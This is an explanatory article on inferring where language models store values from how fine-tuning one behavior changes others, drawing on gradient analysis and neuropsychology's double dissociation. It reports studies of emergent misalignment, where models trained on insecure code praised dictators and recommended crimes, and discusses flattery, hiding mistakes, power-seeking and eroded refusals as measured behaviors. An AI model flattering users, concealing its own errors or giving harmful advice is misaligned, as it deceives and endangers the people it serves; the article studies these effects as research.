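# Using interference between trained behaviors to localize where values are stored in language models

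## What does it mean to say that a model stores a value somewhere?

A large language model is a program that continues text using billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers often train a finished model further on a small set of examples to change one behavior, and other behaviors tend to change too. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code also praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations that had no code in them. *Interference* is a change in one behavior caused by training, editing or merging aimed at another. It can harm or help the affected behavior.

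Interference between trained behaviors is usually a nuisance, but it may also be evidence that the model produces them with some of the same parts. Enough pairs of behaviors that keep changing together might show how the model represents its values. That inference depends on what a value is in a language model, and on what it would mean for a value to be stored in one place rather than another.

### Weights, activations and adapters

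A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back, so the list is a running total that later layers can use, called the residual stream. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies a model with 14 billion weights, 48 layers and 5,120 numbers per token.

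The numbers in the stream and the other signals the model computes are activations, which differ for every input. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they stay the same across inputs until someone trains the model again. Researchers speak of an activation space and a weight space. A direction is a single vector in one of these spaces, and a subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few such vectors.

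Each layer contains neurons. A neuron compares the stream with one fixed pattern of weights and adds a second fixed pattern to the stream, to the degree that the stream matches the first. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the contribution of all the neurons in a layer as Δx = Σᵢ σ(⟨x, w_in,i⟩) w_out,i, where x is the incoming stream, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and w_in,i and w_out,i are the input and output weights of neuron i.

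During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in books, articles, code and forum threads, which produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts the model's weights using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", so that the Assistant's replies are closer to what the developer wants. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

Changing every weight takes a lot of compute, so many experiments freeze the original weights and train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026), the adapter adds Δh = BAh to a signal h. The matrix A reduces thousands of numbers to a handful, and B expands those into a full-length vector. The paper's adapters had fewer than a million weights, on models with three billion. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for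 Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this arrangement as conditional steering, where steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behavior. A holds the directions to detect, and B holds the directions to add when those are present.

### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, such as solving arithmetic problems. A disposition is what it tends to do when several responses are open to it, such as refusing, flattering or deceiving. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives this distinction a mathematical form. For capabilities, it uses a standard model from educational testing. A model with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is now an S-shaped curve and a sets its steepness, so more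 capability always helps. For dispositions, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the disposition's strength lies within a band. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, and a model can miss it by being too timid or too reckless.

How to interpret interference depends on whether it affects a capability or a disposition. A fall in arithmetic accuracy is a loss in any model, but whether a rise in refusals is an improvement depends on whether the model was refusing too little or too much. A lost capability can also look like a changed disposition, since a model too damaged to write a coherent answer is unlikely to give harmful advice. Nadaf therefore counts an answer as misaligned only if a second model, acting as judge, scores it below 30 out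 of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

### What researchers measure

A value is a disposition that stays stable across many topics and situations, or the internal evaluation behind such a disposition. Stability is the hardest part of this definition to meet. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and concluded that answers vary from run to run around a stable centre. Some of their evidence comes from a task in which models guess the emoji that belongs to a tweet, where repeated wrong guesses show persistence more than a value. In their survey data, which are more relevant, 11 of 21 representative models gave answers that varied less than those of any national group of humans.

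The easiest way to measure a model's values is to give it a questionnaire written for people, such as the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which asks respondents how closely they resemble a described person. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collects earlier findings that the results shift with the language of the prompt, the answer format and the order of the questions, and *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) finds that they are similarly unstable whichever scoring method is used. Questionnaires also predict choices poorly. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the questionnaire scores of ten models with the actions they chose in 3,000 dilemmas drawn from Reddit. The correlation was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 in human participants. Rewording the prompts changed the questionnaire scores by about 9% and the choices by 2.5%, which is a reason to trust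 the choices more.

The strongest claim that models have a single system of values rests on forced choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they preferred, drawing the pairs from a set of 500, and fitted a utility score to each state. The scores fitted larger models' choices better, and circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1% in the largest.

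Two later results complicate that picture. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each such outcome, ranging from much less to much more of whatever made it attractive, and compared every version with the same alternatives. A coherent model should choose the stronger versions at least as often as the weaker ones. GPT-5.4 kept the full order in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better in both conditions. One small dip fails a whole series, so these figures do not mean that the choices were random. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that, in every model tested, a single ranking with random noise could not have produced the measured inconsistencies. A search for one common store of value should therefore allow for the possibility of several.

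The refusal rate, a simpler measure, is the share of a fixed set of requests that a model declines. Judged free responses give more information. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* scores 265 values from a model's answers to 43,960 ordinary queries, each of which pits two values against each other. For some values, however, the highest-scoring answers were mostly refusals, so a model's ranking of values partly reflected how often it refused. A change in how often a model refuses can therefore shift the scores of dozens of values together.

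### The interference matrix

An interference matrix is a table showing how much each intervention (row) changes each measured behavior (column). The numbers below are invented and are in percentage points. A difference of up to 3 points is ordinary variation between training runs.

| Fine-tuned to… | Flattery | Hiding its own mistakes | Refusing dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| flatter the user | +40 | +18 | −1 |
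| hide its own mistakes | +12 | +45 | +2 |
| refuse dangerous requests | 0 | −2 | +30 |

The diagonal entries show whether each training run changed the behavior it targeted, and the off-diagonal entries show interference. If training on A changes B but not C, and this pattern recurs when the training is repeated with different random seeds, then A and B may share something that C does not. Here, flattery and hiding mistakes may share something that refusal lacks. There are other possible explanations. Refusals could have stayed the same because the model already refused nearly everything, or the judge could have confused flattery with evasion. The third row supports the inference because it shows that training can change refusal without changing the other two behaviors. Together, these results form what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation.

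Rows can also represent interventions other than training runs, such as ablating a component (removing it from the computation to see which behaviors get worse), steering the activations, or adding a task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. The matrix can also be asymmetric. Nadaf measured how far fine-tuning shifts a model's log-probabilities toward misaligned answers and away from aligned ones. Training on bad financial advice moved this margin by 51 units on medical questions, while training on bad medical advice moved it by 11 on financial questions. The overlap between two directions is the same in either order, so overlap alone cannot explain the difference.

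### Four meanings of "stored"

On the narrowest reading, a value is stored in particular neurons. Disabling them should then weaken that value and little else, and two behaviors should move together only if they use the same neurons. Most off-diagonal cells would be close to zero, with a few large exceptions. Han and colleagues found neurons that made a model express a value more strongly when they scaled up the neurons' activity. But they had picked neurons whose output pointed along a direction already associated with the value, so the finding is equally consistent with a value spread over many neurons.

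On that broader reading, a value is stored in a subspace to which many neurons each contribute a little. To find a direction for a value, Han and colleagues averaged the residual stream over answers that expressed it and subtracted the average over answers that did not. If values are stored this way, interference should come in degrees. Strengthening one behavior should strengthen others whose directions are similar, weaken those whose directions are opposed, and not affect those whose directions are perpendicular. Disabling a few neurons should have little effect. Steering gave a result of this kind. Adding the direction for power made a model seek power and break rules more often on a benchmark of these behaviors, and adding the direction for benevolence reduced both.

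A value could also belong to a persona, a character the model can take on whose traits tend to appear together. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would respond that way. Interference should then follow the traits that go together in people, even when the tasks are very different. It can also affect factual claims. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century speaker might. Interference should also depend on framing. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, but training on the same code does not when the user's prompt explicitly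 asks for it, since writing it is then only obedience. A subspace account is consistent with that result but does not predict it. The two accounts are compatible, because a persona has to be represented somehow and could be represented as a subspace. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

A model may instead have no common store of values, only many separate habits. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces odd behaviors to the separate batches of data used in post-training, from which a model learns accidental cues along with the intended lesson. When asked whether 5+8=13, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. If values are habits of this sort, interference should depend on features that the training and test prompts share, such as format or vocabulary, and should disappear when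 the test prompts lack those features. Lightly rewording the test prompts would not be enough, since the failures reported in the paper mostly persisted after light rewording.

Their study did not train one behavior and measure others, so it supports the existence of such habits but doesn't show that they have no deeper cause. Marks and colleagues discuss a nearly identical arithmetic mistake and guess that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant. Retraining could help distinguish these explanations. If the mistake is a habit, training the model out of it should affect little beyond yes-or-no arithmetic questions, but if it is part of a character, the same training should make the model less contrary in general.

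### Reading and writing

An activation direction shows where information about a behavior is available for later layers to read, while a weight change shows where training changed the model. Treating them as two views of one place is partly justified for small changes. A layer with weights W turns a signal h into Wh. Shifting the signal by δh adds Wδh to the output, and changing the weights by δW adds δWh. The two additions can be equal for any one input, but they differ over many inputs because δWh varies with h and a fixed shift does not. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works this out for the layers of modern models and concludes that weight changes and activation changes can express different functions, even when the activation change may depend on the input.

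*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact, as identified by causal tracing, with the layers where editing the fact succeeds. The tracing results added little to predictions of editing success. After accounting for the layer edited, they explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

Nadaf's experiment suggests that dispositions can behave the same way. Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of a model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed a persona subspace from the activations throughout training, the figure fell to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Preventing weight updates from writing along the persona subspace made almost no difference (26.6%, against 26.7% without the block). The comparison is imperfect because the activation runs trained seven kinds of weight matrix and the weight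 runs trained only two. Removing the subspace from the activations also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and the experiment used only one model.

A weight change is an imprecise guide even to what a model learned in training. Sato and colleagues got their best results on mathematics problems when they kept only two or four of the directions that each part of an adapter writes to, so much of a trained adapter may do little for the behavior it was meant to teach. Other parts reflect the subject matter of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using the first few tokens of random web text. The difference alone revealed the topic of the training data, and adding it to the activations produced text resembling that data. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into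 the fine-tuning set removed most of this trace. A row of an interference matrix from training only on bad medical advice may therefore reflect a shift toward medical topics as well as any change in values.

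## Why does training one behavior change another?

A language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training it on one task also changes weights that other behaviors depend on. For a single small training step, calculus gives the size and direction of this side effect.

### One training step

A loss measures how badly a model does on a task, and training lowers it. Write θ for the list of all the weights, and L_A(θ) and L_B(θ) for the losses on tasks A and B. The gradient g_A lists the slope of A's loss for each weight, that is, how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope:

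θ′ = θ − ηg_A

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the change in B's loss is roughly B's slope for each weight times the change in that weight, added up over all the weights. This sum is a dot product:

L_B(θ′) − L_B(θ) ≈ g_B · (θ′ − θ) = −η(g_A · g_B)

Training on A improves B when g_A · g_B is positive and makes B worse when it is negative. Training on A changes the loss on A itself by about −η(g_A · g_A), which is never positive, so a small enough step does not harm A.

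Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_A = (3, 1), g_B = (−2, 4) and η = 0.1. A training step on A changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.1), which lowers A's loss by 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1.0. The change in the first weight adds 0.6 to B's loss and the change in the second subtracts 0.4, so B's loss rises by 0.2.

Now let g_A = (1, 2) and g_B = (2, −1). The step is (−0.1, −0.2). Changing the first weight lowers B's loss by 0.2, and changing the second raises it by 0.2, so B's loss stays the same while A's falls by 0.5. The interference matrix would show a zero even though both tasks depend on both weights, so a zero does not prove that a model keeps two behaviors in separate places.

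In a large model, chance alone would also produce near-zero overlap. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate that a random step puts only about d/n of its squared length into any fixed set of d directions in a model with n weights. For 1,000 directions and three billion weights, that is one part in three million.

### A kernel between examples

The loss on a task is an average over examples, so g_A · g_B is the average dot product between a training example's gradient and a test example's gradient, taken over all pairs. This dot product is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. It treats two examples as similar if they push the weights in similar directions, even if they look different to a reader.

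*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) derives how training on one input changes the output for another, in a model with a single output f. The gradient of the loss on an example is χ∇f, where χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A gradient step on the training input x′ therefore changes the output for another input x by about −ηχK(x, x′), where η is the learning rate and K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) is the neural tangent kernel.

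A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, so Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use a matrix version. After a step on input x_u with target y_u, the log-probabilities for another input x_o change by

Δ log π(y | x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u)

G is the model's prediction minus the target, so it shrinks as the model learns the training example. K is the kernel, and A converts changes in the raw outputs into changes in log-probabilities. The simplest illustration is a network that reads handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of 9s, which look similar, and has little effect on digits that look different.

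They then fine-tuned six language models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 examples. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. Paraphrases of the training answer became more likely at first, then less likely because G had shrunk and the trained answer was taking up more of the total probability. Answers with their words shuffled became less likely throughout. An answer to a different training question kept becoming more likely, which may be why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with material from another.

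The kernel similarity between ChatGPT's responses was also very high, whatever the responses meant. The kernel reflects style as well as content, so a large overlap between two behaviors is weak evidence that they share a value.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply the same decomposition to dispositions. They track the probability p that a response meets some standard, such as being safe, and find that the effect of a training step contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so an otherwise identical step has roughly 25 times less effect at 99% than at 50%. An interference matrix can therefore show large changes in dispositions that started near 50% and almost none in those that started near 0 or 100%, even if the underlying shifts were equal.

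Training can also leave a lasting change that a model's score doesn't reflect. Huang, Chen and Dong trained models toward a behavior, then away from it until the score was back near its starting point, and then toward it again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behavior. This happened with safe responses, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers could not directly measure the terms of their formula in models this large, so the result is consistent with their theory but doesn't confirm it. It does show that models with the same score can respond differently to the same training.

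### Where the approximation fails

Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Early in training, with a small learning rate, this leaves little more than the sign of each slope. Malladi and colleagues show that the kernel then becomes ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)). In the first example above, the step becomes (−0.1, −0.1), and B's loss falls by 0.2 instead of rising by 0.2. In the second, B's loss falls by 0.1 instead of staying the same. Whether training on A helps or harms B can depend on the optimizer.

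Adam can also make the influence between two examples asymmetric. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that under ordinary gradient descent, the one-step influence between two examples is the same in both directions. With sign steps, it can differ. In the first example, training on A lowers B's loss by 0.2, but training on B raises A's loss by 0.2. Nadaf found that bad financial advice affected medical answers more than the reverse, and the optimizer may have been responsible for part of that difference.

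A second problem is curvature, the change in the slopes as the weights move. Larger steps therefore need a further term, ½ΔθᵀH_BΔθ, where Δθ is the step and H_B measures how quickly B's slopes change. If B's slope for each weight rises by 4 per unit of that weight, the gradient descent step in the second example adds ½ × 4 × (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.1 to B's loss, although the first-order effect is zero. Curvature matters most for behaviors the model has already learned well. At a minimum of B's loss, g_B is zero, so the first-order formula predicts no interference from any task, but a small change in the weights can only raise B's loss or leave it unchanged.

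Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless data erodes refusals because the gradient turns during training. Suppose safety depends on a few sharply curved directions in weight space, and g_A, the gradient for the harmless data, starts out perpendicular to them. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by about −tg_A + (t²/2)(∇g_A)g_A. The second term comes from the gradient's turning, and it can point into the sensitive directions. If it does, movement along them grows with t², and the harm grows with the square of that movement, so early in training the loss of safety grows at least as fast as t⁴.

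The proof assumes that A's gradient turns that way, and measuring this in real models takes too much compute. Springer and colleagues instead measured how far seven fine-tuning datasets moved two small models along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this distance mostly separated the datasets that made the models harmful from those that did less damage. When they used LoRA adapters, it had no clear relationship to harmfulness, which is a serious limitation because many interference experiments use adapters.

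The kernel can also change over a long training run. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative sizes of one example's influences on the others stay roughly stable. Malladi and colleagues tested a stricter condition on a small model with 16 or 64 examples per class, and found that 8 of 14 language tasks consistently met it.

Emergent misalignment may be a case where the assumption fails. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful answers that fine-tuned models had given to questions unrelated to code. For a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one had the more similar gradient 60% of the time in a fine-tuned Qwen model and 87% of the time in a fine-tuned Mistral model, where chance would give 50%. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 55% and 43%. The connection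 seems to form during training, but the fine-tuned models had already trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, which could account for some of the difference.

Gradients can still predict some interference before training starts. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) studies defenses meant to stop a model from acquiring a trait during fine-tuning. Gradient overlap measured in advance correctly predicted that a defense built from an "evil" direction would also work against sycophancy, but that one built from a sycophancy direction would not work against evil. Similarly, Nadaf found that the first optimizer step predicted how far the model would later move toward misaligned answers.

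### What models forget

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on each of 85 tasks. After each run, they measured how much worse the model had become at predicting 141,876 passages of the kind it had seen in pre-training. They then tried to reconstruct the resulting interference matrix from a few simple patterns.

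In the simplest pattern, a rank-1 matrix, each cell is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column: z_ij = α_iβ_j. Here α_i is how much damage task i does, and β_j is how easily passage j is damaged. If two tasks have α values of 1 and 2, and two passages have β values of 3 and 1, the rows of the matrix are (3, 1) and (6, 2). The same passage is damaged most whichever task the model learns. A rank-3 matrix is the sum of three such patterns.

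For the OLMo models, a rank-1 approximation explained more than half of the variation in forgetting, and a rank-3 approximation explained at least about 69%. In a comparison over 19 tasks, rank 3 explained over 88% for the older Pythia and MPT models, around 75% for OLMo-7B and around 65% for the newer OLMo2. So in more capable models, more of the forgetting depends on what the model has just learned.

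Gradient overlap barely predicted which passages a model would forget (its correlation with forgetting was 0.06), and similarity of wording did no better. Forgetting after other tasks predicted it much better. Jin and Ren used the matrix of forgetting for earlier tasks, along with results on only 30 examples for a new task, to predict which of an instruction-tuned model's correct answers would become wrong. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 58 out of 100 on tasks similar to the earlier ones, compared with about 6 for random guessing.

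These matrices measure how much text and how many answers were forgotten, not how values changed, but a matrix of dispositions could have the same structure. Two dispositions might then weaken together across many rows only because both are fragile. A double dissociation is valuable because a rank-1 matrix cannot produce one. In any two rows and two columns of a rank-1 matrix, the product of the diagonal cells equals the product of the off-diagonal cells (3 × 2 = 1 × 6 in the example above), so the diagonal cells cannot both be large while the other two are close to zero.

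### Four routes to joint change

The first-order formula gives the amount of interference, but it does not explain why two gradients overlap. The two behaviors may share computation, or the training may have damaged the model in general. It may also have strengthened an output habit, such as refusing, or changed which character the model plays. More than one of these can happen in the same training run, but they produce different patterns.

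If two behaviors share computation, interference between them should persist when the topic, wording and format of the test change. Disabling the shared parts should weaken both behaviors, and freezing those parts while training the model on one should protect the other. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on one task can degrade another when the two rely heavily on the same components. But sharing computation does not guarantee interference, as the second worked example shows, or determine whether the effect will be good or bad.

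General damage should lower capabilities along with dispositions, and should grow with the learning rate and the length of training. Training of similar strength on an unrelated task should have similar side effects, which would make the matrix close to rank 1. Checking arithmetic or general knowledge is a useful but insufficient control. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, studied models with up to 80 billion weights and found that post-training caused marked drift in robustness and default behaviors as well as loss of knowledge. A low score can also exaggerate the damage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier work that traced such losses mainly to poorer instruction-following, or to the model misidentifying the task in a prompt, while the underlying ability remained.

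The training method itself can shift many behaviors at once, even if nothing else connects them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland show that pushing down a response that is already unlikely also pushes down almost every other response, and moves the probability to whichever one was most likely before. Over eight passes through the data, the average log-probability of the model's top choices rose from −113 to −63, while nearly all the other responses they tracked became less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this analysis to reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO.

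An output habit is a narrower cause of interference. Many refusals open with the same few words, so training that makes those words more likely after one kind of prompt can make them more likely after others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's formula to the first token of a reply to study why models refuse harmless requests. Interference from such a habit should shrink when the test requires a different form of response, such as a choice between two options instead of a free answer.

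*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives evidence that the format of training data affects how misalignment spreads. The experiment fine-tuned models on 12 narrow datasets, one for each combination of three topics (medicine, sports and finance) and four formats (advice, summaries, tutorials and critiques), then tested each model on all 12 combinations. In Qwen2.5-14B, misalignment spread most strongly between datasets with the same format. The model may have learned a habit tied to the format, or a broader disposition that the format helps to trigger, and these results alone are not enough to tell which.

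The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning changes the model's persona, because the model treats its training data as evidence about who is speaking. Nadaf calls this the inference account and contrasts it with an accumulation account, in which broad changes are a by-product of gradient updates to directions that other behaviors also use. The inference account implies that the link between behaviors exists before fine-tuning, because the model already represents different kinds of author. It also implies that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects should make the model more broadly misaligned, since an author who gives bad advice about everything is more clearly malicious or incompetent. The accumulation account implies that spreading the examples should dilute the effect, but Nadaf found that it increased broad misalignment.

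Reddy and colleagues got near-chance results before fine-tuning, which seems to be evidence against a link that exists before fine-tuning. However, their method uses gradients from only the last four blocks of layers, so it could have missed a link in the middle of the network, where Nadaf intervened on the persona subspace (layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48).

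## When does a pattern of joint damage show shared machinery?

Neuropsychologists have long used a table much like an interference matrix to work out which parts of the mind operate separately. Its rows are patients with brain injuries and its columns are tasks. Their reasoning, and the errors they found in it, also apply to language models.

### Patients HM and KF

In the 1960s, the leading theory of memory held that new information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two patients who together provided strong evidence against it. Surgeons had removed parts of both of HM's temporal lobes, and he could no longer commit new events to long-term memory. His short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits forward and five backward. The theory could explain HM if long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory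 needs plus something the surgeons had removed. KF, who had a severe head injury, was harder to explain, and the psychologist Tim Shallice called the case theoretically impossible when he first heard of it. When KF heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he stored new material in long-term memory as well as healthy people do.

An injury that impairs two tasks produces an association, while an injury that impairs only one of them produces a single dissociation. Two patients with opposite single dissociations, like HM and KF, form a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955.

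An association between two deficits is weak evidence of shared machinery, because one injury can destroy two separate systems that lie side by side in the brain. Fine-tuning has a similar problem, since it changes many weights and can alter two unrelated mechanisms in the same run.

A single dissociation is weak evidence of separate machinery, because one task may be harder than the other. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for rare words. Similarly, a slightly damaged language model might still refuse blatant requests for dangerous information but miss subtle ones.

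### One resource, two curves

In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Shallice showed that difficulty can even produce something that looks like a double dissociation. He called such patterns resource artifacts. Suppose that two tasks depend on the same system. Task 1 survives light damage and then collapses, while Task 2 declines steadily. Two patients might then get these (invented) scores:

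| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Light damage | 95 | 70 |
| Heavy damage | 10 | 25 |

The lightly damaged patient does better on Task 1 than on Task 2, and the heavily damaged patient does the reverse, even though there is only one system. Comparing each patient's two scores can wrongly suggest two systems. Shallice instead compares the patients on each task and requires each patient to outperform the other on one of them. A single resource cannot produce that result if losing some of it never improves performance, because the patient with less of it could not do better on either task.

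In an interference matrix, this means comparing the cells within a column, which also avoids having to decide whether a ten-point change in flattery is as large as a ten-point change in refusal. The comparison extends the argument about rank-1 matrices, which required damage to different behaviors to grow in fixed proportion. This comparison requires only that more damage never improves a behavior.

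Dispositions often violate even that assumption. A single tendency toward caution might raise refusals and lower risky recommendations. Training that made one model more cautious and another less so would then produce a perfect crossover with only one process at work. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. They propose a stricter test, called reversed association, which requires one pair of conditions in which both behaviors move in the same direction and another pair in which they move in opposite directions. If refusals and risky recommendations usually move in opposite directions, but some other training raises both, caution alone cannot explain the results.

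They returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). A commentary published with that article, Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence*, shows that the test rules out a single process only if that process pushes each behavior steadily in one direction. Even then, the two processes it reveals may not be independent, because one may be a function of the other. The assumption of a steady direction fails for the dispositions that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe, where more boldness first raises the score and then lowers it. An interference study should therefore measure a disposition's strength, rather than how often it leads to the right answer.

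### Networks without modules

Even a double dissociation that passes Shallice's test may not show that two functions rely on separate machinery. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites a patient, CAV, who could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and another, PW, who could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a small neural network that showed the same pattern without having separate stores for abstract and concrete words.

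The network read 40 words. It converted letters into features of meaning and then into sounds, and a loop of "clean-up" units corrected errors in the meaning. Cutting connections from the letters mostly harmed its reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly harmed its reading of concrete ones. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the network relied more on the loop to read them. It used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but to different degrees. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the two sets "modules".

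The double dissociation revealed two parts that do different work, but not one part for concrete words and another for abstract words. Refusal and deception could dissociate in a language model for a similar reason. A refusal takes a few words, while a deception may take a long, consistent story, so damage to the model's handling of long texts could affect deception alone.

Chance can also produce double dissociations. In Bullinaria's simulations with 30 hidden units, some single units contributed so much to certain outputs that removing one could change those outputs sharply. With 100 hidden units, few contributions were that large. The false double dissociations disappeared in larger networks, leaving a single dissociation in which irregular items were lost more easily than regular ones. But Bullinaria could still get a crossover in a larger network by presenting irregular items about 30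 times as often as regular ones and comparing different kinds and amounts of damage.

Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage such a network many times and report only the most striking cases, they will find opposite dissociations. A matrix with 20 behaviors contains 190 pairs, so some will probably dissociate by chance.

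Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, raise a different objection, about the choice of tasks. They simulated a chip with 3,510 transistors that ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and disabled its transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases this had no effect, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. Disabling other transistors stopped only some of the games, so a neuroscientist might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors actually carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game fails when it needs an operation that is missing.

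*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* suggests that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation, because a game uses many at once. An honesty benchmark also draws on several abilities at once, since a model has to understand the question, know the answer, follow the format and be willing to tell the truth. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* replies that neuroscientists can also stimulate small groups of neurons whose function they know, and see what changes. Researchers can do something similar in language models with steering.

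Davies replies to the critics that a double dissociation, like other evidence, makes some theories more plausible than others, as the cases of HM and KF did for theories of memory. On this view, neuropsychologists never needed a rule by which it proves that two modules exist. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) accept that neural networks blur the boundaries between modules, but still expect researchers to learn something about them from damage. Chater doubts that double dissociation can reliably uncover cognitive structure as a general principle, but would judge each case on its merits alongside other evidence, which in practice is close to what Davies recommends.

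### Mixed neurons and separate functions

Most of this debate concerns parts that an injury could remove, such as neurons and connections. But two functions could be separate even if they use all the same neurons. Neurons in artificial networks often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the networks have no modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that mixed neurons do not imply mixed functions. They define three levels of modularity:

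- **Unit-level:** the two functions use different neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** the functions use perpendicular subspaces, so rotating the axes puts them on separate coordinates.
- **Linear:** the subspaces may lie at other angles, so separating them can also require stretching and skewing the space, within limits.

Suppose two neurons carry two quantities, a and b. If their activities are (a, b), the network is modular at the unit level. If their activities are (a + b, a − b), each neuron carries a mix of both quantities, and silencing either one makes both a and b unrecoverable. But a lies along the direction (1, 1) and b along the perpendicular direction (1, −1), so removing the first direction deletes a and leaves b intact. If the activities are (a + b, b), then a lies along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can put each on its own axis, but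 a general linear map can. Subtracting the second activity from the first gives a, and subtracting a from the first activity leaves (b, b), which is b's contribution.

To test for modularity, Saha and colleagues train a matrix Q that turns a network's activity h into new coordinates z = Qh. One block of coordinates should contain what task A needs, another block what task B needs, and a residual block everything else. They set one block to zero at every time step, convert the result back into ordinary activity and let the network continue. From the changes in accuracy they calculate a double dissociation index:

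DDI = max(min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B), 0)

Here s_A and s_B are the drops in accuracy that the two ablations cause on their own target tasks, and c_A and c_B are the drops they cause on each other's. The index is positive only if the smaller intended effect exceeds the larger side effect.

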